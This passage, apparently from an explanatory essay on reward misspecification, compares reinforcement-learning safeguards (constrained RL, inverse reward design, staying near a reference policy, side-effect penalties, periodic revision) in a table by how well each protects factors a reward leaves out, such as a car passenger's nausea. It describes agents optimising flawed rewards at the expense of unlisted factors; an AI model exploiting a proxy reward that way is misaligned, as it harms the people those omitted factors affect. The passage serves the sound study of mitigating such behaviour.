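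Laidlaw and colleagues argue that constrained reinforcement learning can stop an agent from misbehaving under a flawed reward, but moves the difficulty from designing the reward to specifying the constraints. A limit protects the attribute it applies to, but optimisation within that limit still degrades whatever the reward omits. Other factors benefit only by luck, as when a limit on braking also protects the driver behind.

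### Which methods protect a missing factor

A factor can be missing in different ways. The designer may have listed it but given it the wrong weight. The designer may have left it off the list, but it still affects something the controller records, as lava affected the robot's raw measurements. Or it may not appear in the controller's records at all, like nausea in a car that keeps no history of its own motion.

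| Method | Listed, wrong weight | Unlisted, but recorded | Not recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse reward design | Yes, if it didn't vary during design | Only if the candidate rewards can depend on it | No |
| Staying near a reference policy | Yes | Yes, if the reference policy treats it well | No guarantee |
| Penalty on side effects | Yes | Only if the penalty covers it | No |
| Revision at intervals | Yes, if someone notices | Yes, if someone notices | Yes, if someone notices |
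| Fixed limits | Yes, if it has a limit | Only by luck | Only by luck |

Of the methods here, only staying near a reference policy has both a proof and experiments that cover factors nobody listed. In the simulators, the researchers had written the true reward themselves, and in the language-model task they used a larger learned model in its place. The experiments therefore tested factors that the proxy left out but the evaluation measure included.

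Revision is the only entry with a "yes" in the last column, because a passenger can feel sick whether or not the car records anything. It works only after the harm has happened, and the designers still need a remedy. If they can't measure nausea, they can at least return to an earlier version of the software that made fewer people ill.

Designers can also move a factor from the last column to the middle one without learning how to score it. For example, if they add the past half hour of acceleration to the car's state, a penalty on unfamiliar situations will rise when the car bunches its stops together in a way that human drivers don't. The penalty would then discourage one cause of nausea, even though the reward would still have no term for nausea itself.
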